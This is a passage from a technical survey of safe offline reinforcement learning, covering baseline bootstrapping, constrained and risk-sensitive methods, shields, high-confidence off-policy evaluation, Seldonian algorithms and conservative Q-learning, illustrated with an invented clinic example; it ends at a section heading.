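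On those random MDPs, SPIBB's average return was slightly higher with the estimated baseline than with the true one. With the estimated baseline, its bad runs were worse when the log was very small, but came close to those with the true baseline at around 100 trajectories. Another test used a simulated helicopter with continuous states and a neural network trained to imitate the baseline. With 10,000 transitions, SPIBB improved on the true baseline in 97% of 1,000 datasets, compared with 99% when it knew the baseline exactly. With 3,000 transitions, the figures were 58% and 93%. When the log is small, SPIBB has to copy the baseline more often, and its copy is less accurate.

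### Leaving most decisions to the doctor

An algorithm doesn't have to imitate the doctor's policy if a doctor stays in charge. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) proposes Decision Points RL (DPRL), which recommends an action only if the log contains it at least N times in the current state and its estimated value under existing practice is at least as high as the state's average. Otherwise, DPRL defers to the doctor.

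Sharma and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

Vmax/(1-γ) × √( ln(C(N)/δ) / N )

where C(N) is the number of state-action pairs with at least N rows. In the 50-state benchmark, C(N) is at most 200. With δ = 0.1, the permitted loss at N = 10 is then 17Vmax instead of 234Vmax, and bringing it down to Vmax takes about 3,000 visits per pair instead of 550,000.

They stress that their bound doesn't grow with the total number of states and actions. However, a smaller C(N) does little to lower these figures because it appears only inside a logarithm. If just 20 pairs were well observed, the requirement would fall from 3,000 to about 2,100. Most of the improvement over SPIBB comes from replacing the constant of 32 with 1, and most of the rest comes from removing 2^|S|. Limiting the loss to a tenth of Vmax still requires about 300,000 visits per pair.

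DPRL can also use data that other methods discount. Suppose a treatment can lead to many different conditions, each rare in the log but all with good outcomes. A pessimistic algorithm penalises each rare condition and may reject the treatment, even if the log contains hundreds of good outcomes after it. DPRL averages those outcomes directly. In a gridworld with an expert who made mistakes in a few states, DPRL's bad runs were better than those of SPIBB with an estimated baseline. Estimating the baseline made SPIBB's bad runs noticeably worse there, as it did with very small logs in Simão and colleagues' random MDPs.

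Sharma and colleagues also applied a version for continuous states to intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. This version groups similar patients, and they set N to 50. The program deferred more than 95% of the time, which leaves few recommendations for a doctor to review. Of the methods they compared, only this one had a higher estimated return than the doctors' existing practice.

That estimate comes from off-policy evaluation, and the theorem adds little to it. With 50 similar patients and δ = 0.05, the loss the theorem permits exceeds Vmax for any γ above 0.83, even if only one group of patients is well observed. The permitted loss also includes a term for differences between patients in the same group, which can't be determined from the log.

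### A baseline that is itself unsafe

Recent work still sets its thresholds far below what the theory requires. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) calls the amount of data needed for a tight guarantee prohibitively large, and uses N = 3 or N = 7 in its experiments. Its largest benchmark is a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states and four actions. For this maze, with N = 3, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, even the two-successor bound permits a loss of about 360Vmax.

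They also object that SPIBB assumes the baseline is acceptable, a problem that more data on the baseline's performance would not solve. SPIBB copies the baseline wherever other actions are too rare in the log to judge. If doctors routinely make a harmful choice in some rare condition, SPIBB will go on recommending it as often as they made it, and the new policy will still satisfy the guarantee. Galesloot and colleagues therefore combine SPIBB with a shield, which removes from both the baseline and the new policy any actions that are too likely to lead to states someone has listed as unsafe.

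## Guarantees on cost and risk

A policy can improve on the existing one overall and still do too much harm. Safe policy improvement compares returns, so it accepts a new treatment policy if patients do at least as well overall as before. A regulator may want to limit a specific harm, such as side effects, no matter how much patients benefit otherwise. Subtracting side effects from the reward doesn't enforce such a limit, because a large enough benefit can outweigh them.

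A constrained MDP keeps the two apart. Each state-action pair has a cost as well as a reward, and the cost return J_c(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs. The problem is then to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ κ

where κ is the limit. Suppose that each week of treatment in the invented clinic costs 1 in side effects, and that κ is 1. Current practice has a cost return of 0.38 and always treating has one of 2.09. Always treating is therefore a clear improvement in return, by 1.67, but it breaks the limit twice over. The best policy within the limit treats 32% of flares at random and has a return of 6.85.

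### Putting a price on cost

Primal-dual learning turns the limit into a price λ per unit of cost, and looks for the policy with the highest value of

J(π) - λ(J_c(π) - κ)

The algorithm finds the best policy at the current price and estimates its cost return. It raises the price if the cost is above the limit, lowers it if the cost is below, and repeats. At the end it picks at random among the policies it has found. In the clinic, always treating has a return 2.04 higher than never treating, and a cost 2.09 higher. Always treating is therefore best until the price reaches 0.98, after which never treating is best. The price hovers around 0.98, and the algorithm alternates between the two policies. Assigning 48% of patients to always treating and the rest to never treating brings the cost return to 1.

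Offline, the algorithm has to estimate both returns from the log. Pessimism here means using a low estimate of the return and a high estimate of the cost. The clinic's 1,000 rows give an interval of 6.7 to 8.7 for the return of always treating. Under that policy, patients spend every week either well or in treatment, so the return and the cost return add up to 10, and the cost return is between 1.3 and 3.3. If the clinic assumes 3.3, it can assign only 30% of patients to always treating. It then meets the limit with 95% confidence, whatever the cost return of its current practice, but its return is 6.49 instead of 6.85.

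Proofs for such methods usually assume Slater's condition, that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. The final Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight the method puts on cost, is then at most the return lost by switching to that policy, divided by the amount of room. In the clinic example, never treating leaves room of 1 and loses 0.98 in return, so the multiplier is at most 0.98. If every policy used at least 0.99 of the limit, the multiplier could be as high as 1,000, and it would magnify every error in the estimated cost. Room to spare also matters when the cost estimate is cautious, because a policy that only just meets the limit will usually appear to break it.

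Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that existing proofs for primal-dual methods assume all-policy coverage, because the Lagrange multiplier depends on the estimated cost of every policy the algorithm tries. For a safety problem, the log must therefore contain the dangerous actions too. They conjecture that primal-dual methods can't do without this assumption, citing a similar result for two-player games.

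### A cost bound relative to current practice

Their own algorithm, the weighted safe actor-critic (WSAC), keeps the penalty weight λ fixed and applies it only to cost above that of a reference policy, which can be the behaviour policy. In each round, it picks value functions that fit the log but assign the current policy low rewards and high costs, then improves the policy against them. It returns a policy chosen at random from those of all rounds.

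The theorem measures reward and cost per step, multiplying each return by 1-γ, so that the average cost lies between -1 and 1. With probability at least 1-δ,

cost of the new policy - cost of the reference ≤ O(sampling error + misfit) + optimisation error + Vmax/λ

The loss in reward has the same bound without the last term. The main part of the sampling error is Vmax√(C ln(|F||Π||W|/δ)/N), where C is the averaged coverage coefficient and W is a class of density ratios. The theorem assumes independent rows and function classes that roughly contain every candidate policy's reward and cost values. It does not assume Bellman completeness. The data need to cover only the reference policy, and C can be 1 if that is the behaviour policy. Even then, with γ = 0.99, a million value functions, a million policies, δ = 0.05 and all constants set to 1, reducing the sampling error to 0.1 takes about 31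 million rows.

The term Vmax/λ arises because the penalty weight λ is fixed. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, a policy that adds Δ to the cost incurs a penalty of λΔ and can gain at most 1 in reward, so Δ is at most 1/λ. Wei and colleagues also prove this bound, but their finite-sample theorem is weaker by a factor of Vmax. Their experiments used λ of at most 20, which with γ = 0.99 would make the term at least 5, although the costs of two policies can differ by at most 2. A larger λ shrinks the term but widens the range of the penalised objective, which makes the optimisation error harder to reduce.

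Because the bound is relative, the new policy can exceed the cost limit if the behaviour policy does. An absolute guarantee requires separate evidence that the reference policy is safe. This is easy to get for the behaviour policy, because the log records its costs. With 38 treatments in 1,000 independent rows, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.77 on the clinic's current cost return, with 95% confidence. This is 0.23 below the limit, or 0.023 per step, and λ would have to be about 430 for Vmax/λ alone to fit within that per-step margin.

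### What an average permits

All of these bounds concern expected cost. A policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of a hundred and nothing in the others has an average cost of 10, so it satisfies a limit of 10, as does a policy that incurs a cost of 10 every time. The δ in the theorem doesn't exclude this, since it refers to the draw of the dataset. Discounting also reduces the weight of later harms, so with γ = 0.99 a harm 200 steps away counts for only 13% of its size.

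The table compares the two policies on other measures, ignoring discounting.

| Measure | 10 in every episode | 1,000 in one episode out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a cost above 10 | 0% | 1% |
| Average of the worst 5% of episodes | 10 | 200 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 10 | 540 |
| Worst case | 10 | 1,000 |

A chance constraint limits the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold. If the constraint allows a 5% chance of exceeding 10, the second policy passes, and it would still pass if the bad episode cost a million. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes, takes the size of those costs into account. Entropic risk, (1/β) ln E[exp(β × cost)], gives large costs exponentially more weight.

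A worst-case constraint permits no violations. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) requires the cost return to be exactly zero. When outcomes are random, you can't prove from a finite log that a policy meets this requirement. If an action has caused no harm in 1,000 uses, the 95% upper confidence limit on its risk is 0.3% per use. At that rate, the chance of at least one harm in 100 uses is 26%.

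Wang and Zhang's theorem assumes deterministic transitions instead. Their method starts from all states that are safe at the moment, removes those with too few logged ways of staying in the set, and repeats. A classifier estimates the probability that the behaviour policy stays in the set. If these estimates can be off by 0.05 in either direction, the theorem guarantees recovery only of a set that the behaviour policy stays in with a probability of at least 10%. The classifier's accuracy is itself an assumption, so the theorem doesn't establish how many rows are enough.

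*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the log contains no violations. It therefore gives the algorithm a description of the constraint.

### How much data risk aversion adds

The lower bound that Bahrami and colleagues prove for entropic risk shows what caution can cost in data. They apply the risk measure to rewards, replacing the expected value of the next state at every step with

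-(1/β) ln E[exp(-βV(s′))]

The table illustrates the formula with a gamble that has an even chance of 0 or 100. It uses γ = 0.99, so values lie between 0 and 100. For several values of β, it lists what the gamble is worth and the factor by which risk aversion raises the lower bound on the sample size.

| β | Worth of an even chance of 0 or 100 | Lower bound multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 |
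| 0.01 | 38 | 1.09 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 220 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.2 million |

Under this bound, mild risk aversion therefore requires little extra data, but strong risk aversion requires an impractical amount in the worst case. This is because rare bad outcomes dominate the exponential average, and a log of ordinary size may contain none of them.

Apart from constants and logarithms, the matching algorithm needs 1/((1-γ)d_min) times as much data as the lower bound, where d_min is the smallest share of time that the optimal policy spends in any state. With 100 states and γ = 0.99, this factor is at least 10,000. If the optimal policy never visits some state, the requirement is infinite. This is a problem for a safety theorem, because a policy may be optimal precisely because it avoids dangerous states.

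The theorem also bounds the gap to the best risk-adjusted value but does not limit harm. Bahrami and colleagues note that applying the risk measure at every step isn't directly comparable with applying it once to the total return. An operator who cares about the worst 5% of whole episodes would need a different theorem.

### Computing a shield from the log

The shield that Galesloot and colleagues add to SPIBB, the method that copies the baseline where data are scarce, limits the probability of harm directly. Someone has to supply a list of unsafe states, a list of target states, and a map of which transitions are possible. The log supplies only the probabilities. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

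1. Put a confidence interval around every transition probability, using Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound.
2. For each state and action, compute the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. This assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals and the safest possible actions afterwards.
3. Ban every action for which the probability of failure could exceed a threshold θ.
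4. Remove the banned actions from the baseline, sharing their probability equally among the allowed ones, and run SPIBB with the allowed actions only.

With probability at least 1-δ, every allowed action can be followed in some way that keeps the true risk at or below θ. But the new policy may instead take another allowed risk at the next step, and the shield doesn't account for risks already taken. With θ = 0.2, a shield could allow a policy to take a fresh 20% risk at each of ten steps, which would lead to harm 89% of the time.

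A shield can also be too strict. Suppose treatment in the clinic could cause a severe reaction, but none of the 38 treated flares led to one. Hoeffding's inequality still gives an upper bound of 22% on the risk, so a shield with θ = 0.2 would ban treatment. A bound designed for zero events gives 8%, and Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that tighter intervals are possible. The theorem also assumes that every state has at least one allowed action. When a state has none, their program permits the least risky action and any others with similar risk, and the guarantee at θ no longer applies in that state.

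In 1,000 runs of each method on four benchmarks, the shielded versions generally had higher returns when the logs were small, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In the Pacman maze, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size. On Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses ice with holes in it, shielded policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With large logs, the shielded and unshielded versions performed similarly.

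These results are encouraging, but they measure safety indirectly. Entering an unsafe state gives a negative reward, so a negative average return shows that a policy sometimes enters one, but a policy with a positive return may do so too. In some benchmarks the shielded baseline also got worse as the log grew, because Galesloot and colleagues kept θ fixed at a value chosen for small logs, and the narrower intervals allowed more risky actions.

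### Violations on the benchmarks

Most recent algorithms for offline safe learning have no finite-sample bound on cost, so the evidence for them is experimental. Researchers usually test them on DSRL, a 2023 collection of datasets for simulated robots and driving. They generally divide a policy's average cost by the limit and call the policy safe if the result is at most 1.

Older algorithms often exceed the cost limit. Wei and colleagues compare WSAC with results from 2023 for seven other algorithms on four tasks. Of the other algorithms' 28 average costs, 18 exceeded the limit, and the highest was 4.7 times the limit. WSAC stayed within the limit on all four tasks, but sometimes by collecting little reward. On a button-pressing task its normalised reward was 0.11, while plain imitation scored 0.27 at twice the permitted cost.

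Among the newest papers, Wang and Zhang report that their method met the limit on average cost on all 17 tasks they tried. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for its own method on every task in its evaluation. Both methods try to keep every state safe, but the benchmark scores them on average cost.

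Keswani and colleagues average over 20 episodes from each of three training runs, and use cost limits of 5 or 10. A policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 100 would have a 55% chance of incurring no cost in 60 episodes. If it incurred that cost in one episode out of 20, its average cost would be 50, but it would still have about a 5% chance of incurring none in 60 episodes.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a limit of 10 on every task and the usual threshold of 1. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) scales cost between a minimum and a maximum, so a score below 1 doesn't necessarily mean the policy met its limit. In *OSIL* (2026), a score of 0 is the cost of a policy trained with the true costs, and 1 is the highest cost of any episode. *OSIL* also reports the average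 cost of the worst 20% of runs. For the policy with rare disasters, this average would be 50 instead of 10, if the evaluation is long enough to include a disaster.

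## Testing a finished policy on held-out data

A hospital that can't run a finished policy in a simulator can set aside part of its log before training and later use those rows to compute a lower confidence bound on the policy's return. The bound applies to that policy, not to the algorithm that found it. It can hold even if the function class was incomplete or the learned model was wrong, because the held-out rows weren't used to choose the policy. Yin and colleagues treat evaluation as the normal next step after offline learning, and give the example of traders who backtest a learned strategy before using it.

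### Reweighting whole histories

The held-out rows still come from the old policy, so the analyst has to correct for the difference. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to histories that the new policy would produce more often. If R(τ) is the return of a history τ, then

J(π) = Σ P_π(τ) R(τ) = Σ P_b(τ) × [P_π(τ) / P_b(τ)] × R(τ)

where P_π and P_b are the probabilities of the history under the new policy and the behaviour policy. The last expression is an average over histories from the behaviour policy, so the analyst can estimate it from the log. The unknown transition probabilities appear in both P_π and P_b and cancel, which leaves the weight

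w(τ) = product over all steps of π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

Under the policy of always treating in the invented clinic, a treated flare multiplies the weight by 10, an untreated flare makes it 0, and a week under control leaves it unchanged. About 3.8% of ten-week histories have no untreated flare. If the clinic's 1,000 rows covered 100 patients for ten weeks each, only about four patients would count towards the estimate.

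Jiang and Xie illustrate the curse of horizon with an MDP that has one state and two actions. The behaviour policy picks each action half the time, and the new policy always picks the same one. Over H steps, a history matches the new policy with probability 1/2^H and then has a weight of 2^H. For returns between 0 and 1, the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

2^H × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

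With 10,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.05 for two steps and 12,800 for 20 steps. With 20 steps, there is a 99% chance that no trajectory matches, in which case the estimate is 0. If one matches, the estimate is 105 times its return.

Bernstein's inequality helps because the weights average 1, so their variance is at most the largest weight rather than its square. For 20 steps, the number of trajectories needed for a margin of 0.1 falls from 165 trillion to about 310 million, ignoring constants in the second figure. The number still grows exponentially in H, even though the problem is easy. The log has about 100,000 rows for each action, but importance sampling treats every history as a separate case and doesn't use the fact that all the rows share a state.

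This also means importance sampling doesn't need the Markov assumption, so Murray and colleagues' objection to the 14 variables in OVISS would not by itself invalidate the estimate. However, the analyst must know how likely the doctors were to choose each action, given what the log records. If every estimated probability is 10% too low, the weight of a 20-step history is about eight times too high. Unrecorded causes of both treatment and outcome still bias the result.

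### Cutting off the largest weights

Very large weights are possible but rare. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) reports a test on mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. With 20 steps and returns scaled to between 0 and 1, a single weighted return could in theory exceed a billion, but the largest among 100,000 trajectories was about 316 and the average was 0.191.

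Their method replaces every weighted return above a threshold c with c. This can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound on the new expected value is also a lower bound on the policy's return. If v is the sample variance after truncation, the bound is

average − √( 2v ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

With the threshold c = 100, the last term is about 0.009. Raising c would increase this term, while lowering it would cut off more of the average. The proof requires c to be chosen independently of the data used to calculate the bound, so the method uses a twentieth of the trajectories to choose c and the rest to calculate the bound. The table compares the result with older inequalities on the same problem.

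| Inequality | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Bernstein with the sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson, which uses the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| With truncation | 0.154 |

The bound remains valid even if the new policy uses actions that are not in the log. Histories with those actions add nothing to the average, as if their return were 0, the lowest possible.

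Thomas and colleagues also used a simulator that Adobe had trained on data from a large company's website. At each of 20 steps, a policy chose between two classes of advertisement. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one earned 0.086. With 2 million trajectories, the lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. With 5 million it was 0.0803. The site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so the company could collect this much data within days or weeks. If the company had been able to run the new policy on visitors, about 33,000 of them would have been enough with an inequality of the same type.

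### One candidate and one test

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built this bound into a complete algorithm:

1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy, taking into account whether it is likely to pass the test.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's return.
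4. If the bound is at least the required return, such as that of the existing policy, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the existing policy stays in use.

The probability of returning a policy that falls short of the required return is at most δ, but the probability that a policy falls short given that it was returned can be higher. If the search only ever finds bad candidates and δ = 0.05, each has at most a 5% chance of passing, but every policy that passes will be bad.

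The algorithm tests only one candidate because each extra test is another chance to pass a bad policy. If an analyst ran 20 independent tests of bad policies at δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 64%. The search can consider any number of policies on the training set without weakening the guarantee, but a poor search may find a candidate that fails the test, or one that passes but is only slightly better than the baseline.

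With little training data, the search tends to find policies that look excellent by luck and then fail the held-out test. Thomas and colleagues therefore tried a version that mixes the new policy with the existing one and chooses the proportions by cross-validation. On mountain car, this reduced the number of trajectories needed for an improvement from 900 to 400. They also found that conservative policy iteration, a 2002 method with its own theorem about improvement, would not have changed the policy at any point in their gridworld experiment.

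They also tried two approximate tests. Student's t-test treats the average of the weighted returns as normally distributed. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the observed values and measures how much the average varies. With the bootstrap, the algorithm found improvements from as few as 50 trajectories. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that such bounds can reduce the data required by an order of magnitude, and combines the bootstrap with learned models of the environment.

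These approximate bounds have no finite-sample guarantee, though they did well in the experiments. On the gridworld and marketing problems, none of the methods approved a policy worse than the baseline. On mountain car, fewer than 0.6% of the approvals were wrong, well below the 5% that the tests allowed.

Approximate tests are riskier for costs than for returns. When a log misses a rare large weight, the estimate is too low, which is cautious for a return but understates a cost. In the earlier 20-step example, a log with no matching trajectory gives an estimated cost of 0 with a sample variance of 0, so a t-test would put the upper limit on cost at 0. An analyst can avoid this by measuring the harm avoided and computing a lower bound on that.

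Thomas and colleagues also ran the procedure repeatedly, using each approved policy to collect new data. The paper bounded the total probability of error by 2δ, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to kδ for k rounds. With δ = 0.05, the total error probability over ten rounds could therefore be as high as 50%, and keeping it to 5% would require δ = 0.005 in each round. The version they recommend also reuses test data that influenced earlier decisions, so its guarantee is exact only until the policy first changes.

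### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, extended the idea from returns to other measures of undesirable behaviour. The user supplies a measure g, which is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably. The algorithm a, given a dataset D, must satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Such algorithms are called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. According to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a Seldonian algorithm must be able to answer "No Solution Found" because the user's requirements may be impossible to meet or the data may be insufficient. An algorithm that always gave this answer would satisfy the definition, so we also need to know how often an algorithm finds a solution.

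In the diabetes experiment, a policy determined how much insulin a simulated patient should inject before meals. The measure g was the increase in dangerously low blood sugar compared with the existing treatment. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, which gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 1.5% on its failure rate. It could find improvements with three to six months of data.

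The task is easier than it seems because its horizon is short. In the Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a tutorial version of this experiment, the only action each day is to choose two settings of an insulin calculator, so the weight has only one factor. The behaviour policy picks the settings at random from a square, and each new policy picks from a smaller square with a third of the area, so the weight is 3 inside the smaller square and 0 outside. With 2,000 held-out days, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 8% of the reward range.

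The tutorial's developers fixed the area of the new region because the algorithm, when allowed to choose it, shrank the region until it contained only a few days of data. With 5 of 2,500 days in the region, the weight would be about 500, and the same margin would be 14 times the reward range.

Later work has applied the approach to other problems. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes a 2021 method by Satija and others that aims to match or beat the baseline on each of several objectives, and a 2020 method by Chandak and others for environments that change over time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the same data split and a test based on an upper bound on unsafe behaviour. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm certifies the solutions it returns but can't regulate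 a policy someone else has already trained. A hospital could still run the held-out test on a vendor's policy, but a failed test wouldn't show how to make the policy safe.

### Lower variance in exchange for assumptions

Doubly robust estimation combines importance sampling with an estimated value function Q̂. For a single decision, the estimate from one row is

Q̂(s, π) + w × (r − Q̂(s, a))

where Q̂(s, π) is the average predicted value of the new policy's action. If Q̂ is too high, the correction is negative on average and cancels the error. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any Q̂ fitted on separate data, as long as the weights are correct. It is also unbiased if Q̂ is correct and the weights are not, which explains the name. For several steps, the method makes a similar correction at each step, weighted by the product of the probability ratios up to that point.

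A good value function makes the corrections small, but random rewards and transitions keep them from reaching zero. In the 20-step example with one state, suppose the new policy's action earns 1/20 or 0 at each step with equal probability, so the true return is 0.5. The table gives the standard error of three estimates from 10,000 trajectories.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 5.2 |
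| Doubly robust, with a perfect value function | 0.36 |
| Averaging the action's rewards at each step | 0.0016 |

Even a perfect value function can't remove the exponential growth, because the weight of the last correction can still be 2²⁰. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* extends the doubly robust method and reports that the extension's mean squared error is often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods. But a low average error in experiments doesn't provide a confidence bound for a new dataset. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so analysts use normal approximations instead.

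Fitted-Q evaluation gives the same result as the last row of the table when there is only one state. It uses the Markov assumption to avoid products of ratios, but it also requires state-action coverage and, if the function class is restricted, completeness.

*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) also avoids importance sampling. Like the intervals described earlier, its interval runs from the lowest to the highest return predicted by the value functions that fit the data. These value functions come from a bounded class of smooth functions.

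### Choosing settings and comparing candidates

Every offline algorithm has settings that the developer must choose, such as MOPO's penalty weight λ or SPIBB's threshold N. Developers normally compare several versions on validation data, but here the validation score is an off-policy estimate. Fitted-Q evaluation also requires choosing a function class for the evaluator, and the Bellman error on the log is an unreliable guide to that choice because of the double-sampling problem. Importance sampling needs no function class, but over long horizons its scores may be mostly noise.

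An analyst can use an unreliable validation score to choose a policy if the final test doesn't depend on that score. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* compares candidates with a biased version of importance sampling, which has lower variance because it divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories, but it doesn't use this score in the final test. A hospital could likewise choose λ with fitted-Q evaluation and reserve separate data for a single strict test. Errors in the choice of λ might then make the hospital miss a better policy, but wouldn't raise the probability of approving a bad one above δ.

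An analyst can also test several candidates on the same held-out data by dividing δ among them. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) gives the general form of the error for N policies as √(ln(N/δ)/n), multiplied by a factor for the mismatch with the data. Testing 100 candidates instead of one makes the Hoeffding margin 1.6 times as wide, or requires 2.5 times as much test data for the same margin. This increase is modest when the weights are small, but when they are large, there may be too little data to test even one candidate usefully.

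Guaranteeing accuracy for every possible policy takes much more data than guaranteeing it for one. Suppose a problem has 1,000 states, ten actions and ten steps, and the log covers every state-action pair equally. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the sample sizes that Yin and colleagues give for finite state spaces imply that evaluating one fixed policy to within 1 on a scale of 0 to 10 takes about a million episodes. Evaluating every deterministic policy at once takes about ten billion by their bound. Setting data aside for testing avoids this larger requirement but leaves less data for training.

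To choose among candidates, an analyst needs only the correct ranking. A method that overestimates every return by 3 still ranks the policies correctly. Errors that vary between policies can change the ranking even when they are small, if the policies have similar returns. In the clinic, always treating has a return 1.67 higher than current practice. If the two estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, current practice would rank first about 12% of the time.

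Benchmarks can measure how well a method ranks policies because a simulator provides the true returns. They typically use rank correlation, or the return lost by choosing the top-ranked policy. A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice, since a method may order nine mediocre policies correctly and still rank a harmful one first. A high correlation on a benchmark also may not hold on a hospital's log, which may have different coverage and a longer horizon.

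### When the bounds are informative

The largest possible weight depends on how far the new policy departs from the old one at each step and on the number of steps. In the table, the old policy picks each of two actions half the time, and the new policy picks one of them more often. The entries are one-sided Hoeffding margins for 10,000 trajectories, returns between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05.

| New policy's probability for its preferred action | 2 steps | 5 steps | 20 steps |
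|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.39 | 12,800 |

A cautious change is easier to evaluate, but its improvement may be too small to detect. If the clinic treated 12% of flares instead of 10%, the largest weight over ten weeks would be about 6, and 10,000 patients would give a margin of 8% of the scale. The gain in return would be less than 1% of the scale.

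The same trade-off applies to continuous actions, such as doses. If both policies draw doses from bell curves with the same spread but different averages, the ratio of their probabilities has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) uses an inequality that only requires the weights to have finite variance. With 20 steps and 10,000 trajectories, the margin is about 0.05 if the new policy shifts every dose by a tenth of a standard deviation, and 960 if the shift is a full standard deviation. This inequality is also much more sensitive to δ than Hoeffding's. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 widens the smaller margin from about 0.05 to 0.5.

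If the logged decisions were partly random, the log can be used to test policies that differ more from the one that collected it. Jiang and Xie note that companies often add a little randomness to systems that make one decision per user. If a website picks one of ten advertisements at random for 10% of its visitors, each advertisement has a probability of at least 1%, so no new policy can have a weight above 100. With a million visitors and one decision each, the margin is 0.12 by Hoeffding's inequality and about 0.025 by an inequality that uses the variance.

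Without randomisation, more data may not help. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) studies websites that always show the same ranking to the same kind of user, and finds that bias, rather than variance, becomes the main problem. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) includes a separate term for this bias in its bounds for single decisions. Its bounds also cover the whole distribution of outcomes, so they apply to the risk of bad outcomes as well as the average.

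If the clinic only wants to estimate the chance that treatment clears up a flare by the following week, the weight is at most 10. With data from the first visits of 10,000 patients, the margin is 0.12, so the lower bound on the chance of recovery would be about 0.68, well above the 0.3 chance with waiting. If the clinic wants to estimate the return over ten weeks, the weight can be as large as ten billion.

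## Deep offline algorithms compared with their theorems

Many deep offline algorithms come with a theorem that the policy they learn is at least nearly as good as the one that produced the data. If such a theorem gave a useful number, a hospital would depend less on a held-out test. The best-known example is conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and tested on simulated robots and video games.

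### A penalty on unfamiliar actions

CQL trains a neural network to predict Q(s, a), as ordinary deep Q-learning does, but it adds a penalty to the squared Bellman error that training minimises:

α × (average Q of the current policy's actions - average Q of the logged actions)

The penalty lowers the values of actions that the policy favours but the log rarely contains, and raises the values of logged actions. In a finite state space, each round of training gives a pair the value

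r(s, a) + γE[V̂(s′)] - α( π(a | s)/π_b(a | s) - 1 )

where π_b is the behaviour policy. The invented clinic has treated one flare in ten, so for the policy of always treating the ratio is 10, and CQL lowers the value of treatment by 9α in each round.

Let D(s) be the average of π/π_b - 1 over the new policy's actions in state s. It is zero when the two policies agree. Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL then looks for the policy that maximises

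return in the estimated model - α/(1-γ) × (average of D along the policy's path)

If the clinic treats a share p of flares, D is (p - 0.1)²/0.09 in a flare. The table shows the policy that CQL would choose with unlimited data.

| α | Share of flares treated | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 or less | 100% | 7.91 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 7.13 |
| 1 | 14% | 6.37 |
| 5 | 11% | 6.26 |

The penalties in pessimistic value iteration shrink as the log grows, but this penalty depends only on proportions. With α = 1, the clinic would treat 14% of flares no matter how many patients it had seen. Kumar and colleagues point out that a larger log allows a smaller α, but the user has to lower it.

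### The lower bound and the improvement theorem

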